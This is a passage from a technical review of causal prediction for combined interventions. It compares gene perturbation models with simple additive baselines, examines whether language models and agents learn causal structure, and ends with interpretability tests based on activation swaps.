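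Suppose every intervention changes four genes by −4, −4, +4 and +4, and one intervention also has its own effects of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Its total changes are −3, −5, +5 and +3. A model that predicts only the shared shift, whichever gene is targeted, has a Pearson delta of 0.97 for this intervention.

Viñas Torné and colleagues found this pattern in practice. For single genes absent from the training data, the average over all treated cells had a higher Pearson delta than CPA, GEARS and scGPT in all ten datasets. For pairs where neither gene was in the training data, this average beat GEARS, the best of the three, by 11%. Their framework, Systema, focuses on the effects specific to each intervention. Using it, they conclude that predicting the effects of unseen interventions is much harder than the usual scores suggest, though some methods partly recover the effects of groups of genes with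 related functions.

Their baseline for pairs whose genes are both in the training data also exposes a weakness of Pearson delta. The baseline averages the two single-gene results instead of adding the effects, so it predicts exactly half the change that the additive baseline does. Correlation ignores the size of the change, so both predictions get the same Pearson delta, and the measure can't distinguish a system where effects add from one where they average.

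Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that the average treated cell had a higher Pearson delta than GEARS and scGPT, but there was no significant difference for the 20 genes that changed most. The average also cannot distinguish between interventions, because it is the same for all of them. When the researchers ranked interventions by how well the prediction for each matched the observed result, the average did no better than chance.

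### Newer comparisons are less one-sided

Results on PerturBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2024, were more favourable to deep learning, with some deep models beating a linear model on pairs. In a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues note that several recent benchmarking studies have looked for measures on which foundation models do better, and conclude that "the jury is still out".

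*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets, four of which include double gene perturbations. Additive and linear baselines often beat more complex models when the training data included one or both genes of a pair. But PerturbNet, a deep model that generates whole populations of cells, was much better than the others at identifying which genes changed most.

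The ranking of pairs also depended on the measure. Predicted activities correlated better with observed ones for buffering pairs, but predicted *changes* in activity correlated better for synergistic pairs. Li and colleagues explain that buffered cells stay closer to untreated ones, so predicting little change works well, whereas the larger effects of synergistic pairs are easier to distinguish from noise.

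One recent model does beat the sum on two measures. Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, trained a fairly simple network on 105 single genes, with information about each gene from databases, text and protein sequences. To predict a pair, the network:

1. Predicts the cell's gene activity after activating A.
2. Takes that prediction as its starting point and predicts the result of activating B.
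3. Repeats both steps in the opposite order and averages the two results.

The effects of two gene perturbations may not add up, because the second acts on a cell that the first has already changed. The researchers used 20 pairs to choose when to stop training and tested the model on 111 others.

| Measure | Better direction | OCCAM | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson delta | Higher | 0.853 | 0.833 |
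| Mean absolute error | Lower | 0.0123 | 0.0147 |
| Overlap with the genes that really changed | Higher | 0.281 | 0.283 |

The sum was better at a fourth task, distinguishing the correct pair from the others.

These gains don't necessarily mean the network learned interactions. The additive baseline combines three averages from limited numbers of cells, so it includes the noise from all three. A network that smooths out some of this noise can beat the baseline even if it also does little more than add the effects. OCCAM's Pearson delta was 0.013 higher than the baseline's even on the 36 pairs whose effects were closest to additive, where there was little interaction to learn.

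Its advantage was twice as large, 0.026, on the 36 least additive pairs. This is only weak evidence that it learned more than addition, because Bendidi and colleagues chose those pairs for their distance from the sum. They recommend relying on the full set of 111 pairs for this reason.

### Which of these models are causal

None of the seven models in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' study has an explicit SCM, so their failure says little about whether one would help.

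| Model | How it represents interventions | Learned causal graph? |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer, UCE | A large pretrained network, adapted to the task | No |
| CPA | A learned shift in a latent space | No |
| GEARS | A network that uses known relationships between genes | No, its graph is not a learned causal graph |
| OCCAM | A network applied once for each targeted gene | No |
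| Zhang and colleagues' network, PerturbedVAE | Changes to the mechanisms of a latent SCM | Yes |

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce PerturbedVAE in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*. They argue that most of the variation between cells has nothing to do with the intervention, and that ordinary training can hide the small part that does. Their model therefore has one group of latent variables for the cell's background state and another for whatever responds to interventions. A penalty keeps the background variables similar in treated and untreated cells, and a linear SCM connects the variables in the second group.

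After training on single-gene perturbations, PerturbedVAE predicted the effects of perturbing pairs of genes with a root mean squared error of 0.447. A simple nearest-neighbour method had an error of 0.489, and the foundation models UCE, scFoundation and Geneformer had errors between 0.56 and 0.61. In a separate comparison, however, the additive baseline, which sums the single-gene effects, did slightly better than PerturbedVAE (0.442 versus 0.449).

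Jiang and colleagues emphasise that PerturbedVAE had an R² of 0.98 for individual cells, whereas the additive baseline's R² was negative. This doesn't reverse the result. If squared error and R² were calculated from the same sets of predictions and observations, the method with the lower error would also have the higher R², so the two scores must summarise the data in different ways.

They also compared PerturbedVAE with four earlier latent causal models, using a different procedure whose errors aren't comparable with the 0.442. On pairs, the errors were about 0.46 for SAMS-VAE, 0.57 for sVAE+, 0.61 for Zhang and colleagues' network and 0.85 for SENA, a variant of that network. PerturbedVAE did slightly better than SAMS-VAE. The errors vary widely across these models, so a causal design doesn't guarantee accuracy.

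These comparisons also don't show how much the causal graph contributes. Jiang and colleagues tried removing the penalty on the background variables, but that version still had a graph. A more informative test would remove the graph and keep everything else the same.

Their theory also doesn't determine their predictions for pairs. The theorem gives assumptions under which the latent variables can be recovered from the tested conditions. To predict a pair, they switch on two genes in the input to a network that has only received one at a time. The network's response therefore depends partly on its built-in biases, as it does for an ordinary network that maps switches to outcomes.

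### Cell lines as a second intervention

Predicting the effect of a known intervention in a new cell line is a similar problem. If the cell line counts as an environment, the task is to combine the change of line with the gene intervention. The equivalent of the additive baseline is

ŷ(gene, new line) = y(gene, old line) + y(0, new line) − y(0, old line)

One measures the effect in an old cell line and adds it to untreated cells of the new one. But two cell lines may differ in many mechanisms, so the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is much less plausible for a change of cell line than for two gene activations.

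Bendidi and colleagues tested this baseline, averaging the effects over several lines when they could. For HepG2, which OCCAM had seen under other interventions, the model's Pearson delta was 0.400, compared with 0.233 for the baseline. For two lines that its predictor had never seen, the baseline had the higher Pearson delta, but OCCAM was better at telling interventions apart. For H1, one of these two lines, each of the study's five deep models had a mean absolute error at least ten times that of predicting no change.

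Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, use a linear model, BiPert, that allows each cell line to respond in its own way. They write the effect of intervention p in line ℓ as

y(p, ℓ) ≈ V(ℓ) · U(p)

U(p) is a short list of numbers that describes the intervention and stays the same across lines, and V(ℓ) is a matrix that converts it into changes in gene activity for a given line. Once researchers have measured some interventions in a new line, they can estimate its matrix and predict the effects of the others. A second version adjusts the average effect from earlier lines and needs as few as ten measured interventions. Sharma and Zelezniak report that BiPert outperformed existing methods that don't use outside biological knowledge.

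Li and colleagues found that no method worked consistently across the cell types in their benchmark. Success depended both on how similar the untreated cells were and on whether the two cell types responded to the intervention the same way. Methods can therefore succeed across quite different cell types and fail across similar ones.

### What data could separate a causal model from a sum

If the effects of two interventions add, a perfect causal model makes the same prediction as the additive baseline. The Norman data are close to additive, because only about 4% of the values in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' analysis showed a detectable interaction. Noise may hide smaller interactions, but they would make little difference to the scores.

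Suppose that noise gives the additive baseline a typical error of 1 for each of 1,000 genes, and that 40 of the genes also deviate from the sum by 3. The baseline's total error, on the square-root measure above, is √(1,000 + 40 × 9) = 36.9. A model that predicted every interaction perfectly, with no other errors, would have a total error of 31.6. But if it also made an independent error of 0.6 on each gene, its total error would rise to 36.9, and it would appear no better than the baseline despite having learned all the interactions.

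Scoring the interactions separately would help. Li and colleagues recommend that models for pairs explicitly predict the part of the effect that the sum leaves out. That requires data with interactions strong enough to measure, and the type of intervention affects how strong they are. CRISPR activation is somewhat like adding a constant to a gene's mechanism. Knocking out a gene is closer to a hard intervention, which can block the effect of an upstream gene, as the pump did in the drug example. Pairs of knockouts from the same pathway would therefore be a harder test for the sum.

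Testing more gene pairs would also help, especially if researchers chose pairs for which a causal model and the additive baseline predict different outcomes. Random pairs are mostly uninformative when most effects are additive.

Noise limits how small an interaction anyone can detect. The interaction for one measured gene is

y(A,B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(0)

which includes the noise of four averages. In the version of the Norman data that Bendidi and colleagues used, there are about 450 cells per single gene, 260 per test pair and 9,702 untreated cells. If a measured gene varies equally between cells in every condition, the standard error of its interaction is about 0.09 times its standard deviation between cells. With more than 100,000 values to check, only interactions several times that size stand out clearly. Halving the standard error would take four times as many cells.

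Researchers could also make more use of the cells they already have. A causal model predicts how genes vary together, which can distinguish two systems with the same averages, such as the pump and the second drug source, but most scores in these benchmarks use only averages. Even Li and colleagues' measures of the spread between cells treat each gene separately, so they can't show whether a model correctly predicts which relationships between genes remain after the intervention.

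## Agents and language models trained without an explicit causal model

Most of the gene models that predicted less accurately than simple addition had no causal graph, but they also had only about a hundred single-gene interventions to learn from. Language models and agents can learn from many more interventions. Text describes clinical trials, repairs, recipes and failed experiments, and an agent's log records what it did and what happened next. A network trained on enough of this data might learn to predict the effects of actions without being given causal variables or a graph.

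Agents and language models trained without an explicit causal model could plausibly still learn enough causal structure to predict new combinations of interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what can be inferred from passive data about a system, but a language model that only reads reports of experiments still sees the results of interventions. The theorems about robust agents imply that a capable enough agent has causal information however it learned. Do-PFN, which learned from simulated SCMs, already predicts the effects of single interventions without a graph. Leaving the structure implicit also avoids recovering causal variables from raw data, a step where many explicit methods fail.

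### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a network could learn to experiment just by imitating recorded experiments. Their simplest system has five variables, A to E, and a new random causal graph connects them in each episode. An expert program sets each variable in turn and observes the results. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best variable to set. The network learned to imitate this expert from recordings and took no actions of its own during training.

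In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The network then acted in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, found the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than simple rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E, and better than strategies based on correlations. The network had to intervene in the new system to succeed, not just observe it.

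In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that set had never occurred in training.

These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, since the recordings contain interventions and the network carried out new ones. The network learned a procedure for discovering causal links, which is more useful than a list of known links. But the procedure tests one variable at a time. Lampinen and colleagues note that if variables interact, the experimenter has to intervene on groups of them, up to the size of the largest interaction. The theory of combined interventions has the same requirement, so learning to experiment doesn't remove the need to test some combinations.

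The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It played a game with objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each round, one of these properties matters, and the player wins by picking the object that is unique in that property. The player isn't told which property it is, but can find out by altering objects before choosing. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties mattered. Chinchilla could then play correctly when the third one mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had searched for examples that worked well, so this is evidence of what the model could do with a very good prompt.

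In another experiment, agents learned from data in which the winning object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so they couldn't tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. False explanations would presumably influence agents just as strongly, which is a concern for models trained on text of mixed quality.

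### Are language models causal parrots?

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes the opposing case that language models cannot be causal and only repeat causal facts from their training data. For example, a language model can get the fact that altitude affects temperature from an encyclopedia article, whereas a scientist can learn it by analysing measurements from many places. The paper formalises this with a meta SCM, a structural causal model whose variables can be causal facts about other systems. Text written by people who know that altitude lowers temperature will contain correlations between questions about that effect and the right answers, and a model can learn those correlations like any others.

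Zečević and colleagues describe learning causal facts from text as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the text states the causal assumptions that passive data normally lack. Text also contains false claims, which would explain why language models give wrong causal answers. In the paper's tests, the language models of the time were weak even at repeating causal claims from text.

A language model could answer a question about altitude correctly by repeating its training text. Repetition can't explain how Lampinen and colleagues' agents used a link that was absent from all their training episodes, though these agents worked in tiny systems much like the ones they had trained on. Asking a language model about a newly invented system is a better test than asking about altitude, because the model has no fact to recall.

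### Tests on invented systems

Such a test can either state the mechanisms or require the model to infer them. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well language models answer without written reasoning, includes a test that states them. Each of the test's 5,250 questions describes a fictional system in which, for example, one substance becomes active when another is toxic, unless a third blocks the effect. The model must name the one change to a starting variable that would put a target variable into a given state. The longest questions require tracing 15 steps. This tests whether a model can use mechanisms it is given, which is only the last step in predicting the effects of interventions in a real system.

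*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) sets the harder task of inferring the mechanisms. Each system is a small, randomly generated SCM whose variables are all measured and are either true or false. The model receives tables of data from several conditions, each with known hard interventions. It must write a logical formula, such as "A and not B", for every variable that isn't a starting variable. A program then runs these formulas under the interventions in the data and under new ones, and any set of formulas that produces the right values counts as correct.

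One version gives the model the causal order of the variables, while another requires it to infer the order too. The table gives results for 250 systems in each version. "Everything right" means the formulas reproduced all the data and predicted every new condition perfectly.

| System | Reproduced all the data, order hidden | New conditions predicted perfectly, order hidden | Everything right, order known | Everything right, order hidden |
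|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 70% | 34% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 60% | 29% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 43% | 26% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 42% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 38% | 15% | 10% |
| Symbolic search | 90% | 89% | 60% | 54% |

The last row, symbolic search, is an ordinary program that looks for formulas that fit the data. It beat every language model but still failed to get everything right in almost half the systems with a hidden order. The data often fit more than one SCM, so even a perfect reasoner could choose the wrong one. GPT-5.4's main weakness was finding formulas that fit. When its formulas reproduced all the data, they got every new condition right 47% of the time, not far below the 60% for symbolic search.

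With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 usually found most of the causal links, scoring 0.89 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but it found exactly the right direct causes for every variable in only 28% of systems. When models found all the right causes, their formulas were usually right too. Batzoglou also added data to some systems until a search could find no alternative SCM that fitted. Hiding the order still made the task harder for these systems, so ambiguity in the data doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

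These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only repeat causal facts, because the training text can't have contained the answers. Some models still fail almost completely, though language models in general no longer do. With the order hidden, DeepSeek Reasoner reproduced all the data for none of the 250 systems, and Kimi K2 did so for fewer than 1%. Grok 4.3 did worse than Grok 4, so newer versions aren't always better.

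The scores probably understate what language models can do in practice, because Batzoglou allowed no tools or second attempts. A model that can run code could write its own search program. The scores also date from May 2026 and don't separate new combinations of interventions from other new conditions.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that language models struggle with counterfactual questions because their training data contain factual questions and outcomes, and nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome. This makes counterfactuals hard to learn from observation, but it matters less when a question states all the mechanisms, because the answer can then be calculated. In the earlier trial where Y := X xor U, for example, anyone who knows the equation can work out that a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment. On the benchmarks CLadder (2023) and CounterBench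 (2025), language models did badly on formal causal questions, including counterfactual ones, but both benchmarks predate the models in the table.

### A direct comparison on untried pairs of actions

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, October 2026), a single-author preprint, compares networks with and without causal structure on combinations of actions that never occurred in training. It does not test language models. Its simulated systems are small, with 10 or 20 variables that affect one another from one time step to the next. Each network trained on 10,000 steps, about half of which included an intervention that set one randomly chosen variable to a random value.

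A planner then used each network to choose among six actions:

1. Predict the next three steps after each action.
2. Discard any action that would push a chosen safety variable over its limit.
3. Pick the remaining action that does most for a goal variable, or do nothing if no action seems safe.

The safety variable is downstream of the others, so the network has to predict indirect effects. The score is

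(violations − oracle's violations) / (violations when predicting no change − oracle's violations)

where the oracle is a planner that knows the true equations. A score of 0 is as good as the oracle, and 1 is as bad as assuming that actions do nothing. If the oracle broke the limit 10% of the time and the no-change planner 35%, a score of 0.18 would mean 14.5% and a score of 0.28 would mean 17%.

The structured model has a separate small network for each variable and learns which variables affect which. An action replaces the network for its target. The other three models take the action as an ordinary input. Madapathi also ran each of them with a correction that overwrites the targeted variables with their new values and uses the network only to predict what follows. These are the scores for the 10-variable systems:

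| Model | One variable set | Two variables set | Two set, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, given variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | Already built in |
| Autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Recurrent network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Structured, learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

With the given variables, the structured model recovered the graph perfectly in all 15 runs. For single actions, its lead over the corrected autoencoder was within the noise. For pairs of actions, it was safer in 13 of the 15 matched runs. On the two 20-variable systems, the structured model scored 0.40 for pairs and the best alternative scored 0.54.

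The correction closes between 39% and 52% of the gap for pairs, depending on the network. A designer can therefore get much of the benefit by telling an ordinary network which variables an action sets, without learning a graph. The rest of the advantage comes from more accurate mechanisms. After 500 training steps, the structured model hadn't removed any arrows, but it still did much better than the others on pairs. A separate network for each variable seems to help even without a correct graph.

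With learned variables, the structured model performed worst. An instruction to set the third real variable changed the third learned variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond. Madapathi concludes that choosing the right variables matters more than how the model represents an intervention. However, the penalty that removes arrows also caused much of the failure. Without it, the model with learned variables scored 0.31 on pairs, better than any uncorrected alternative.

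The comparison favours the structured model in several ways. The simulated systems have the same form as the model, with separate mechanisms and additive noise, and the targets of all actions are known. The other networks receive a 0 for every variable that the action doesn't set, so their input doesn't distinguish these variables from ones set to 0. The comparison also doesn't include a planner that just adds the two separate effects, so the results don't show whether the structured model would beat one.

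In an earlier version of the paper, Madapathi claimed that the structured model reduced violations 36-fold compared with a transformer, but withdrew the claim after finding that the model had learned a graph with no arrows. The graph's structural Hamming distance of 8, which Madapathi had taken as a sign of accuracy, came from missing all eight arrows in the true graph. The original task also needed no causal graph, because each action directly set the safety variable or the goal variable.

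### When more varied actions are enough

A second comparison found less benefit from a graph. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studies networks that learn from recordings of several expert agents working together. The experts' hidden intentions can mislead such a network. If a car always moves off when the car beside it does, the network may miss that both are responding to a green light. Ghosh's remedy is to make the experts act at random some of the time:

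probability of an action = (1 − σ) × expert's probability + σ × random probability

As σ rises from 0, the same situation occurs with a wider variety of actions, so the network can separate the actions' effects from the intentions behind them.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs made better predictions, but this association disappeared among models with the same level of action randomness (σ), because more random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions. Given the same data, a network without a graph did as well as one with a graph. But the graph helped when the agents could see only part of the environment and when the layout was new, and a corrupted graph was worse than none.

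The two studies are compatible. Ghosh randomised the actions of all the agents at once, so the training data contained many combinations. Madapathi's training data contained none, and that is where the separate mechanisms helped most. The studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it fits the theory, in which a network must rely on an assumption about how interventions combine unless it has seen enough combinations to learn their effects directly.

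An agent that chooses its own actions can look for the most informative ones. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for intervening where its estimate of the causal graph is most uncertain. The agent keeps several graphs because causal relationships can change with circumstances. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it's unlocked. In one simulated test with unfamiliar states, the method predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, compared with 31% and 36% for two networks without a causal graph. An earlier method that also learns several graphs reached 58%, a difference well within the margin of error. A reference model labelled "oracle" scored only 34%, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from finding the right graphs.

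### World models built from objects

Dividing a scene into objects is a compromise between a fully causal model and a network that treats the whole image as one input. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, present STICA, an agent that learns from camera images by trial and error. It has four parts:

- A slot-based encoder represents the objects and keeps the fixed background separate.
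- A transformer predicts how every object will change after an action.
- Two further networks choose actions and estimate future reward, using sequences that the transformer has imagined.
- An attention mechanism gives each object a score for its relevance to the decision and mostly ignores those with low scores.

On eight navigation tasks with simulated robots, STICA earned an average reward of 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, a leading agent that represents the scene as a whole. STICA was best or tied for best on seven tasks, but on one of the simplest it earned 13.6 while DreamerV3 earned 19.1. In another set of tasks, STICA pushed an object to its goal in 33% of attempts, compared with 16% for DreamerV3. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

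These gains provide little evidence about causal models. When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of STICA on two of the tasks, the object-based world model alone added only a marginal improvement. More of the gain came from the networks that choose actions and from the attention mechanism. The researchers also say that they use "causality" to mean dependence between parts of the network's input, not causality in the sense of causal inference. They did not test new combinations of interventions.

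### Testing whether a network contains a causal model

Good predictions don't show how a network produces them. A more direct test is to intervene on the network itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use interchange interventions, which swap internal activations between two inputs:

1. Write down a causal model of how the network might solve the task, and match each of its intermediate variables to a group of units in the network.
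2. Run the network on a source input and record the activations of one group.
3. Run it on a base input, but replace that group's activations with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model, and check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model agree. If it is 100% over all pairs of inputs, the causal model correctly describes how the network uses those variables.

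Geiger and colleagues' example is a tiny network that should output "true" only when two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. It is right for all four possible inputs. The proposed causal model is that h₁ represents x₁ and h₂ represents x₂. To test this, take the base input (0, 1) and replace its h₁ with the one from the source input (1, 0). According to the causal model, both inputs are now 1, so the output should be "true". But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an accuracy of 81.25%. The network always gives the right answer, but it doesn't compute it in the proposed way.

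Interchange intervention training adjusts a network's weights so that its output after each swap matches the causal model's output after the same swap. In the example, one update raises the accuracy to 100% and leaves the answers to ordinary inputs unchanged. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training error is zero over all swaps, the network implements the causal model.

One of their larger tests uses images of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is a 5, for example, the answer is the bottom-left digit. Swapping in the activations for a different bottom-left digit should then change the answer to that digit. The researchers also tested navigation instructions and logical relations between sentences. On all three tasks, their method generalised better and matched the causal model more closely than training on additional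 examples or training the network to report the intermediate variables.

A swap can also create an internal state that no input produces, such as h₁ = 0.45 with h₂ = 0.5 in the small example. Training on swaps therefore prepares the later parts of a network for combinations of intermediate values that are missing from the data, which might help it predict combined interventions. But the method needs the right causal model in advance, so it can't discover one.

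### What activation swaps can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more than such tests can support. They apply the levels of seeing, doing and imagining to the inside of a language model, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
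|---|---|---|
| Activations in one layer predict refusal | The layer contains information about refusal | The model uses that information to refuse |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it works the same way on new kinds of prompt |
| A change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

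Joshi and colleagues cite cases where researchers could read a concept from a model's activations with high accuracy but could not reliably control the model's behaviour by changing those activations. In other cases, removing a component suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the effect did not hold on other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that choosing internal variables raises the same identifiability problem as causal representation learning. If the sentiment and topic of the training texts always change together, no method can tell which activations represent which. Automatically generated descriptions of a network's features don't solve this, because they can score well even on random structure. They therefore recommend that studies state which quantity they measure, which interventions they cover and which alternative explanations would fit the same evidence.

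The warning about counterfactuals applies only partly to neural networks. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with some activations swapped, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to an earlier state and try a different treatment. This makes the result of any one swap easy to check. The results are uncertain for swaps and prompts that nobody has tried, including several swaps at once.

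Even a perfect match between a network and a causal model would show only how the network computes its answers. If an arrow in the causal model points the wrong way, a network that implements the model exactly will make the same mistake about the world.
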